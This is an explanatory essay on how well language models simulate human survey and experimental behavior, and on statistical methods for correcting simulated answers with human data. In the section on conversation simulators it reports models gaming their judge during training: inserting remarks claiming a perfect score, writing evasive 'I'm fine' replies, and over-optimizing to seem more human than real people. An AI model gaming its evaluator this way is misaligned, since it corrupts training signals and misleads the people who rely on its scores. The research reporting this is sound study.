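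The same spread is therefore too narrow for a silicon sample and too wide for guessing what one person will say.

### Is the information missing from the persona?

A defender of digital twins can reply that this blames the model for not knowing facts it was never given. If nothing in Ana's persona relates to buses, nobody could tell from it that she is keen on the bus charge. Kinzinger and Hartmann make the general point in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) that no set of inputs captures a person completely, so every twin necessarily leaves something out.

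Twin-2K-500 provides good evidence for this reply. The model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but under 1% on the 29 questions outside the policy task. Age, party and religion give some indication of what a person thinks of a policy, but they may be of little use for the other questions, many of which come from experiments on biases in judgment.

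Park and colleagues' interviews fit the same pattern. The transcripts contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This would explain why the twins built from these interviews did better than guessing the most common answer on the survey, but no better than guessing the average choice in the games. The newer model may also have helped, but nobody has run it on the Twin-2K-500 questions.

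The reply can be only part of the explanation, however. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the records behind the personas. This standard statistical method predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many facts and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the new studies, compared with 4.4% for the twins, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much information about people's deviations as the twins used.

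The regression, however, was trained on other participants' answers to the same question. Its training data could show, say, that anxious people tend to oppose a proposal, whereas the model had to infer this from general knowledge. So the comparison shows that the records contained the information, but not that a model could have extracted it without those answers.

Peng and colleagues' version of this test is more favorable to the twins. They trained XGBoost, a more flexible method, on the same records. XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to a new question to match the twins' correlation on it, while the twins needed none. But even with answers from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29.

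Both explanations seem to be partly right. The better of the two regression results, 15.4%, is only about a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable, so most of the stable signal is either missing from the records or hard to find in them. The twins also made poor use of the signal that was there. How the persona is written may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) argues from earlier results that accuracy depends on how a person's answers are organized as well as how many the model gets.

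More background of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the twins' accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An assistant trying to predict whether Ana would pay for more buses would probably learn more from asking her one question about buses than from hearing another hour of her life story.

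## Why do simulated answers differ from human ones, and does training on human data help?

A more detailed persona can't correct every error in a simulated answer. Some errors come from the text a model learned from, some from the later training that made it an assistant, and others from details the question leaves out. Researchers have tried to correct these errors by training models on records of what people did and said.

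### Text about behavior

People write about their behavior selectively. A man may announce online that he is going to take the bus more often, then drive to work every day for a year without mentioning it. A model trained on web text would learn from the announcement but have no record of the driving. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists this selective reporting among the root causes of unrealistic simulation but does not test the claim.

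The SimBench results offer some indirect support. Hu and colleagues scored each model from 0 (no better than giving every option equal probability) to 100 (a perfect match with the human answers). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45, scored 41. Models generally did best on survey questions about opinions and worse on moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. GPT-4o-mini's exaggerated link between climate beliefs and tree planting looks like the same kind of error. But choices between gambles may also be harder to predict, whatever the model was trained on.

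### Training to be an assistant

The evidence on instruction tuning is better. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (people split evenly over the options). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed most. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (a 75–25 split on a yes-or-no question), and became a loss above that. The invented bus question, where each answer drew between 15% and 25% of people, has an entropy of 0.99, which is in the range where tuning made models worse.

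Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to something that people do write, so the model has to keep some probability on every common answer. RLHF rewards outputs that raters like, and a model can get that reward by always giving the answer they like most.

Tuning still helped on balance, so this isn't a reason to go back to base models. In a statistical breakdown, tuning gained 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lost only 1.7 through narrower answers. However, the researchers read option probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned models for percentages, because each method suits that type of model. Sampling individual answers from a tuned model may lose more of the spread than was lost here. Letting models reason for longer made no real difference.

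Tuning may also make simulated people too nice. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often matched human answers less closely than an even spread across the options would have. When Zhou and colleagues had models play customers of an airline or a shop, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic in how they talked to the service agent. Both results fit a bias towards agreeable answers, but neither separates the effect of tuning from that of the rest of a model's training.

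### Studies the model may remember

Models may also repeat published results from their training data. This probably matters more for a single famous finding than for predictions across many experiments. For example, digital twins showed a preference for a default option only in the classic experiment, while GPT-4 predicted the results of many experiments just as accurately when they were unpublished.

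Rewording a study is an easy way to check whether a model has memorized it, provided that people answer the new version too. Changing a few words can turn a lie that spares a friend's feelings into one that gets him fired, and people's moral judgments would change accordingly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers to moral scenarios did not consistently follow the human ones after such rewording. The models may have memorized the originals, but they may instead have judged each scenario by its general topic and given little weight to the changed words.

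### What the prompt leaves open

In an experiment with people, the researcher can change a product's price and keep everything else the same. With a simulated shopper, the model fills in details such as income, local shop and memory of last week's prices, and it may fill them in differently at each price.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested whether changing a product's price in the prompt also changes what the model assumes about the rest of the situation. They used 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price, and first asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in blanks about the situation. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date. These are sensible guesses about real shops, where a very cheap yogurt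 may be about to expire, but they are wrong for an experiment that sets prices at random.

Then they asked whether the customer would buy. Among 991 people from a representative American sample, purchases fell steadily as the price rose. Simulated purchases rose with the price at first, then fell. The simulated curve kept this shape even without the price of zero, which shoppers rarely see.

The prompt is ambiguous between two questions, which causal inference writes differently:

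P(purchase | price = $6) and P(purchase | do(price = $6))

A prompt that gives a product's price as $6 can be read as two different questions. The first is about shoppers who find the product at $6, where the price also suggests other things about the situation. The second is about what happens if someone sets the price to $6 and changes nothing else. Since the answers differ, no model can get both right from the same prompt, however capable it is.

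Stating the missing facts helps only partly and can introduce new errors. Demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. Adding traits to the persona reduced the error at first, but adding more increased it.

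Describing the experiment in the prompt worked better. Stating that the price was random and giving its range reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and over 60%. Some of this gain may instead come from the role assigned to the model, which changed from a customer to an expert at predicting customers. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 percentage points to 40. That is still poor, since guessing 50% every time would never be off by more than 50 points.

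The same problem could affect a simulator used to interpret feedback. If the persona describes a traveler as caring more about time than money, the model may also simulate her as rich. The resulting change in her simulated thumbs-up rate would then partly reflect her implied income.

### From representation to choice

Gui and Toubia asked about the background facts and the purchase in separate prompts, so they could not show directly that one drove the other. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for such a link inside a model.

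Walsh and Barkett tested several models for the realization effect, a finding about gambling and investment. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still win back, and less after a loss they have settled by handing over the money. Walsh and Barkett described such situations to the models and asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The models responded to the descriptions, but unlike people, they bet more after larger settled losses.

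Next, they examined Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over 756 descriptions of settled outcomes and subtracted the average for 756 matching descriptions of open ones. The resulting direction in the model's internal space also separated settled from open outcomes in descriptions they hadn't used to find it, so the model does represent the difference.

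To test whether this representation affects the bets, they pushed the model's internal state along the direction while it answered, towards "settled" in some runs and "open" in others. One push should have raised the bets and the other lowered them, but both raised the average bet slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero.

The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pushes barely affected anything. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, a strong push with a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. Perhaps the direction they found is not the one the model uses. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a simulator acts on a preference or belief just because a researcher can detect it inside the model.

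### Ten million recorded choices

If ordinary text contains too little behavior, researchers can train models on records of it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected Psych-101 for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The dataset contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what they won. Many of the experiments are learning tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

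They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained added ones, equal to about 0.15% of the original number. The training score counted only the human choices, so the training did not aim to make the model better at writing instructions. Training took about five days on one GPU.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing and measured the probability each model assigned to the choices people actually made. The table shows their scores converted into typical probabilities (geometric means). The cognitive models are mathematical theories that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

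| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, after training on other numbers | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur beat Llama in every row, and it beat the cognitive models on all but one of the familiar experiments. Its result in the last row is less impressive. The questions there were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five options. If the experiment did too, assigning each option a 20% probability would have done slightly better than Centaur.

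### What does Centaur base its predictions on?

Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without knowing what the buttons do. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur still outperformed those models when the researchers removed the task, but did worse than the models on other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

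In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four of the tasks that Centaur predicts best with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When the prompt contained only the earlier choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. That seems too strong, because the rest of the prompt showed real people pressing other buttons. Those people had never received the instruction about J, so a good predictor should have concluded that they weren't following it. The test does show that Centaur relies heavily on earlier choices when the prompt includes them.

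Oh and Gobet (2026) give the best reply to the shortcut argument in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data. In 27 experiments, they kept the earlier choices but replaced what people saw and won with generic placeholders. This removed about three quarters of what the models had learned and left their predictions worse than chance. Earlier choices alone therefore can't explain these models' performance, and probably can't explain Centaur's either, since its training was so similar.

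Another objection seems more serious for simulation. A model that predicts a person's next choice well may still fail to play a whole session as a person would. Suppose a person picks machine A 55 times and then, once its payouts drop, picks machine B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it picks the same machine all 100 times, even after the payouts drop.

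Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play such sessions, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. After the payouts changed, Centaur switched machines less clearly than Llama did, although it was better at predicting the next choice. In some runs it never switched. In another task from its training data, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had found that, on the same task, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The two teams measured different things, and players can earn similar amounts in different ways.

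Centaur also lacks some human limits. In the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers reports that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

How much these failures matter depends on how the simulator is used. A simulator that interprets a real user's feedback only has to predict the next response from what the user has already done, which Centaur does well, but one that supplies feedback in place of a user has to produce the whole sequence of responses itself.

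### Learning from surveys and conversations

Centaur's data consist mostly of laboratory tasks. For surveys, Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. After training on this dataset, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, gave answers 26% closer to the human distributions in studies it had not seen, and performed 13% better than GPT-4o. When the training data included some of a study's conditions, the model's answers for the other conditions improved by 71%. The method therefore helps most when a researcher has already run part of the experiment on people.

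Larger models have since caught up without this training. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on SocSci210 questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 77 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78, while their own 8-billion-parameter simulator, which was trained on such questions, scored 75.

That simulator, OdysSim, is one of three from 2026 built to reproduce what people write in conversations. All three start from versions of Qwen3-8B and use reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge, but they differ in what the judge rewards.

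*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model, HumanLM, for correctly describing a user's state of mind, meaning their belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or communication style. A judge compared each description with the user's real reply. The model also earned rewards for complete replies that made the same points as the real ones. Models that only imitated people's replies picked up their tone but often took the opposite side. HumanLM's average score for matching the content of real replies was 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 before training and 10.3 for a version rewarded only for its replies. In a separate test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the closest in 41% of cases, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models.

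OdysSim aims more broadly. Zhou and colleagues first trained base models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 sources, including chats with AI systems, online discussions and film dialogue. They then trained a separate expert for each of 23 tasks and combined the experts' best answers into one model. It averaged 64.6 across the tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and did best in conversation. For many tasks, though, the same judge supplied the training reward and the final score. A customer service test is better evidence because it compares the simulator with real people on an unfamiliar task. OdysSim's reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, while real people scored 93.5.

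The models also learned to game the judge during training. In one social task, they inserted remarks into the dialogue saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. They did this in 20% to 25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty, which almost eliminated the behavior. In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the models learned to write replies like "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues changed the scoring and, for some tasks, rewarded replies of a realistic length.

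Turing-RL rewards replies that the judge can't tell from the real person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed the judge a user's history, the real reply and the simulated one. The judge gave a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply seems to be), and the basic reward was:

(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

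The reward is capped at a score of 5 because early versions learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all receive the same reward.

Human judges then tried to pick out the real reply. In chats with AI assistants, they chose Turing-RL's reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator rewarded for matching the content of real replies. On Reddit, the two simulators were about equal, at 50% and 52%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% may mean that some of the exaggeration remained despite the limit. The score is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a reply can sound exactly like Ana and still oppose the bus charge she supports.

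### What training leaves

Training on human data can correct a wrong average or an artificial style, especially when the new questions resemble those in the training data. OdysSim's first stage of training made replies about as long as people's and more than halved the use of stock assistant openings. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on answers from their survey about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The average error fell from 53 percentage points to 13, or to 11 when the prompts explained throughout that the price was random.

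However, the wrong training data can make the prompt ambiguous again. Adding Amazon purchase records, whose prices were not set at random, raised the error to 23 points without the explanation but only to 12 with it. More real human data is therefore not always better.

Models trained on human data still struggle with unfamiliar kinds of experiment. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained model at predicting new people in familiar experiments, but only three of the 14 beat it in 18 new experiments. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the last, so a wider range of experiments would probably help more than extra participants. Centaur did worse on SimBench than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, scoring 8.5 against 16.6. But it preserved more of the disagreement between people, which suggests that a good simulator would need both instruction tuning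 and training on human data.

There is less evidence that training on human data helps models simulate individuals. The comparison with the item mean showed that the model trained on SocSci210 captured very little of how one person differs from another.

These datasets also record only what people said or did, not what they wanted. HumanLM comes closest to capturing what they wanted because it tries to infer their goals and emotions, but its judge checks those inferences against the written reply. If someone writes "Great, thanks!" to be polite, HumanLM receives a reward for describing the user as satisfied.

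## How can simulated answers be combined with human data without biasing the result?

Training on human data makes a simulator's errors smaller, but some remain, and nobody knows how large they are on a question that people haven't answered yet. Some researchers compare simulated and human answers on a few questions and, if they match well, trust the simulator on other questions. Others ask a small sample of people the new question and use their answers to correct the simulated result.

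### Why a good record is not enough

Hullman and colleagues call the first approach "validate-then-simulate". For example, some researchers found that models reproduced the results of trust games and argued that they could therefore be used to study human trust more broadly. But even small errors in a model's answers can be related to what a study is investigating.

Suppose the town council wants to know how much more support the bus charge has among people without cars than among car owners. The simulator overstates support by 3 points among people without cars and understates it by 3 points among owners. If the groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the overall average, but the simulator overstates the difference between the groups by 6 points.

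Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) generalize this result in *Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a black box and identify two things a researcher must know to use its outputs in place of human measurements: that its training data doesn't overlap with the material used to test it, and that its errors don't distort the particular quantity being estimated, as happens when the errors differ between car owners and everyone else.

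Keeping every error small limits the bias but doesn't rule it out. Ludwig and his coauthors prove that a model avoids bias on every possible research question only if it reproduces the human measurement exactly in every case. Roughly, this is because for any answer the model gets wrong, some research question depends on that answer.

No simulator will meet that standard, and most researchers don't need one that does. They have one question, and errors of 3 points would hardly matter if the effect were 30. But they need human answers to that question to know that the errors are that small. High average accuracy isn't enough. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

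Ludwig and colleagues also had five GPT models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts, and then measured how the labels related to the company's stock returns. The size and even the direction of the relationship changed with the model and prompt. Without human labels to show which version was right, a researcher could keep changing the prompt until the result looked good.

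A researcher can estimate a simulator's average accuracy over a fixed list of scenarios, with a known margin of error. To do this, the researcher lists every scenario of interest in advance, such as all versions of a game within a range of payoffs, runs a random sample of them with people, and measures the simulator's accuracy on that sample. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the list, and even if average accuracy is high, the errors may be related to what the researcher wants to study.

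### Correcting the simulated average

The second approach doesn't require the simulator to be accurate. Its best-known version is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small set of real measurements with many predictions from any machine-learning system.

Suppose the council simulates support for the bus charge, from 0 to 100, for a very large set of personas that match the town. The average is 62. It also polls 200 randomly chosen residents and simulates those same 200 people. The residents average 55 and their simulated counterparts average 61, so the simulator overstated support by 6 points. The corrected estimate is:

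62 + (55 − 61) = 56

In general, with *Y* for a human answer and *f* for the simulated one:

estimate = (average *f* over all personas) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the paired people)

If the 200 are a random sample of the town, the second term equals, on average, the town's true mean minus its simulated mean. Adding the simulated mean therefore gives the true mean on average, however biased the simulator is.

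The estimate of 56 is one point above the real people's average of 55. The same sum can be written as 55 + (62 − 61), where 62 is the simulator's average for the whole town and 61 is its average for the 200 people polled. The lower average for the 200 suggests that the poll happened to reach slightly less supportive residents, so the method raises the estimate by a point to make up for that.

How far to trust this adjustment depends on how well the simulator tells supportive residents from unsupportive ones. Researchers can therefore multiply it by a weight, λ:

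estimate = 55 + λ × (62 − 61)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. The choice of λ therefore affects only the estimate's precision.

The guarantee holds only if the 200 people come from the same population as the personas, or the researcher reweights them to match it. If they are volunteers from a public meeting about buses, the correction pulls the estimate towards the views of people who attend such meetings. Their answers also must not have been used to train the simulator. Even when these conditions are met, "unbiased" means right on average over many possible samples, so a particular sample of 200 can still be unrepresentative by chance.

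### What the simulation is worth

With unlimited personas, the simulated average has no sampling error, and all the uncertainty comes from the *n* paired people. If human answers have standard deviation σ, simulated answers have standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between them across people is ρ, the variance of the estimate is:

(σ² − 2λρσ*s* + λ²*s*²) / *n*

This is smallest when λ = ρσ/*s*, and the variance is then:

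σ²(1 − ρ²) / *n*

With the human sample alone, the variance of the estimate is σ²/*n*, so adding the simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². The table shows how many people would have to be polled without a simulator to match the precision of polling 200 people with one. The last column assumes that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Correlation across people | 200 people are worth, with the best weight | With λ = 1 |
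|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

With a correlation of about 0.2, the average for the digital twins built from 500 survey answers, the simulation would add the equivalent of eight people to the poll. The best weight would also be 0.2, and the council's estimate would be 55.2, barely different from the poll's. At full weight, the simulation would add more noise than it removed.

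How well the simulator predicts differences between individuals therefore limits the gain, even when the goal is only to estimate an average. A simulator that gets the town's average exactly right but can't distinguish one resident from another adds nothing, because the method guarantees an unbiased result without assuming that the simulated average is right. A researcher who wants to benefit from an accurate simulated average has to assume that it is accurate, as in the first approach.

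Claims that a model is "worth" a certain number of people can also refer to how much training data another algorithm would need to match it. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calls this amount of human data the model's equivalent sample size. By a similar comparison, the same twins were worth about 180 people, because XGBoost needed that many people's answers to predict as well as they did. This is useful to know when there are no human answers, but it doesn't mean that the twins can replace 180 people in a poll.

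Measured gains have been modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human participants as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative extra observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective human sample size to at most 11,275. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above, adjusted for having only ten simulated decisions per human one. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

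Gains should be larger when a person's background strongly predicts the answer, as party does for votes, or when the task is to label text and people mostly agree on the labels. But the gains are limited because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. With the 38.8% noise in the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, even a simulator that predicted everything else would make data from 200 people only as informative as data from about 515.

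Another practical objection is that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the correction well, those answers may be all they need. This seems right at a correlation of 0.2, where polling eight more residents would be simpler. The method makes more sense when participants are expensive or hard to find, as in some medical studies, and the simulator's answers have already correlated more strongly with human answers on similar questions.

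### Randomized experiments

In an experiment, the researcher can make the same correction separately for the treatment and control groups. Suppose a leaflet raises simulated support by 8 points. Among the real participants, the simulator overstates support by 9 points with the leaflet and by 5 without it. The corrected effect is 8 − (9 − 5), or 4 points.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop a family of such estimators for experiments in which every participant's answer is predicted but only some participants give a real one. The estimators remain unbiased for the average treatment effect even in small samples. Some use a separate weight for each condition, in case the simulator predicts one better than the other. Others simulate every persona both with and without the leaflet, so that whatever makes a persona generally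 supportive of buses largely cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other.

The mixedsubjects software also divides a budget between people and predictions. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) gives an example in which a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. For $5,000, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated people, which cuts the standard error from 0.060 to 0.043. But the data are invented, and the predictions have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with the outcomes. If the correlation were 0.2, adding predictions to the 970 people would give at most the precision of about 1,010 people, and the same budget would buy 1,000 people without any simulation.

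In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) recommend the simpler method of adding the prediction to an ordinary regression as another variable describing each participant. The regression then estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and moves that weight towards zero if they are useless. They tried this on two experiments from the digital twin studies, each with 600 people, using GPT-5.4 to make the predictions. Both experiments tested whether more people choose an option when it is the default.

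| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect according to people's answers | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Effect when twins fill in the condition each person didn't see | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Correlation between predictions and answers | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Change in variance, correction at full weight | +36% | +8% |
| Change in variance, regression | −2% | −14% |

The digital twins' uncorrected predictions reversed the direction of the default's effect on green energy. Using the same predictions in the regression did not make the estimates worse. With 600 people, the estimates were about as precise as they would have been with 613 people and no predictions in one experiment, and 695 in the other.

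Simpler data can work as well as a language model's predictions, or better. A standard regression on ten facts from the participants' earlier surveys reached a correlation of 0.20 for organ donation. In an experiment on an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while users' own past behavior reduced it by 15.5%. Arbour and colleagues expect language models to help most when the available information is text that is hard to turn into numbers.

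### Preference comparisons

Reward models learn largely from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Language models can make these comparisons cheaply, but they often pick whichever answer comes first, and their preferences differ from people's. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human comparisons to correct a large number of simulated ones.

They assume that each judge, meaning each language model making comparisons, has a score for every item and a fixed bias *b* towards the first position. When item *i* comes first, the log-odds that the judge prefers it to item *j* are:

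score of *i* − score of *j* + *b*

When *i* comes second, the bias is subtracted instead, so showing pairs in both orders separates the bias from the scores. DIAL then finds the pattern of scores the judges share and uses the human comparisons to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, human preferences follow it.

This leaves much less to estimate from the human data. Ranking 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 differences, whereas the simplest version of DIAL estimates one number. But this version can never fully match human preferences that don't follow the judges' pattern. To a first approximation, if the mismatch adds 0.01 to the average prediction error (measured as log loss), this version predicts better than a fit to human comparisons alone up to about 900 comparisons, and worse after that. DIAL therefore has an adaptive version, which sets the judges'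 weight by estimating how well each possible weight would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and more than 410,000 simulated judgments. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the human data alone did not reliably produce finite scores with fewer than 800 comparisons. (A chatbot that wins every comparison, for example, gets an infinite score.) Even with fewer than 800, DIAL's rankings agreed well with those from separate human data. When the researchers limited the simulated judgments to 2,000, adding human comparisons improved the adaptive version but hardly improved the version that relied fully on the judges.

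DIAL uses the same basic idea as prediction-powered inference, but it can gain more because it makes stronger assumptions. Its scores will be biased if people's preferences differ from the judges' in a way that a small human sample can't reveal. It also estimates one set of preferences for everybody, so an assistant can't use it to learn what a particular person wants. And it learns to reproduce human choices even where people picked an answer because it was long or flattering.

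### A checklist for simulation studies

- Are there human answers to the same question, from the population that the conclusion is about? If not, the result is a forecast.
- Did the researchers measure the error in the quantity they report, such as a treatment effect or group difference, or only in individual answers?
- Did they choose the model and prompt before seeing the human answers used for the test, or on separate data? If they tried several, do they report them all?
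- Could the model have seen the study or its results during training?
- Does the simulation do better than a cheap alternative, such as the item mean, a regression on known facts or the human sample alone?
- Does the margin of error reflect the number of real people, or does it shrink whenever someone runs the model again?
- If the conclusion is about individuals, how well do the predictions follow differences between people on the same question?

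## Why does learning preferences from feedback need a model of human error?

Correcting simulated answers against human ones gives a better estimate of what people would say, but people don't always say or choose what they want. An assistant that infers preferences from people's choices therefore needs an observation model that allows for their errors.

### The standard model of a choice

For two options, the Boltzmann choice model is:

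P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

The left side is the probability that a person picks A. The rewards rA and rB measure how much the person wants each option, and exp is the exponential function. The number b sets how reliably the person picks the option they want more. At b = 0 they are equally likely to pick either option, and when b is large they almost always pick the one with the higher reward. With b = 1, the person picks A 73% of the time if rA exceeds rB by 1, and 95% of the time if it exceeds rB by 3.

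*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) explains that reward models for language models typically use this formula with b = 1, called the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until their differences make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Fixing b does not affect the ranking, because doubling b and halving every score gives the same probabilities.

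Suppose raters compare a confident answer with a hesitant one and pick the confident one 70% of the time. Solving the formula for the difference in rewards gives ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 in favor of the confident answer. Suppose also that a confident tone adds 1.2 to this difference, whatever the answer contains. Without the effect of tone, the difference is 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35, so the hesitant answer is better, and raters would pick the confident one only 41% of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for tone ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and an assistant trained on it will learn to sound confident.

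Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, just as adding simulated participants does. The problem also can't be detected from a poor fit. If tone adds 1.2 to the score of every confident answer, the inflated scores fit the choices perfectly.

A researcher could measure the effect of tone by showing raters the same content in both tones. An effect of 1.2 means they would pick the confident version 77% of the time. But this experiment can't show that the effect is an error. The raters may want confident answers, in which case the original 0.85 was right.

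### Opposite wants, identical behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle questions like this. They describe a person by two things: a reward R, and a planner p that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Take an invented commuter who catches the fast train every morning although the slow one is cheaper:

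| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To save time | Picks the best option | Takes the fast train |
| To waste time | Picks the worst option by her own standards | Takes the fast train |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the fast train whatever she wants | Takes the fast train |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel in every situation, so watching her elsewhere doesn't help tell the first two descriptions apart. If engineering work made the slow train the quicker one, she would switch to it under both. But an assistant that believed the second description would book her the slowest journey it could find. The planner in the third row ignores the reward, so that row is compatible with her wanting anything.

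When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each description. The second description needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the first. The third is among the shortest possible, because any description that produces her behavior must contain enough information to specify that behavior, and the third contains little more.

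A realistic description would probably be longer, since it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, but the reversed description is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the right reward, at least in any programming language that can express the reversal briefly.

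Choosing between these descriptions requires a normative assumption. If we assume that the commuter is usually fairly good at getting what she wants, we can rule out that she is trying to waste time. The 1.2 counts as an error if we assume that a rater checking facts would not want tone to count. Observation can't confirm either assumption, because the descriptions they rule out predict the same behavior as the ones they allow. Yet people make such judgments about each other all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. The Alignment Forum post with the Kasparov example suggests that language models could supply these assumptions.

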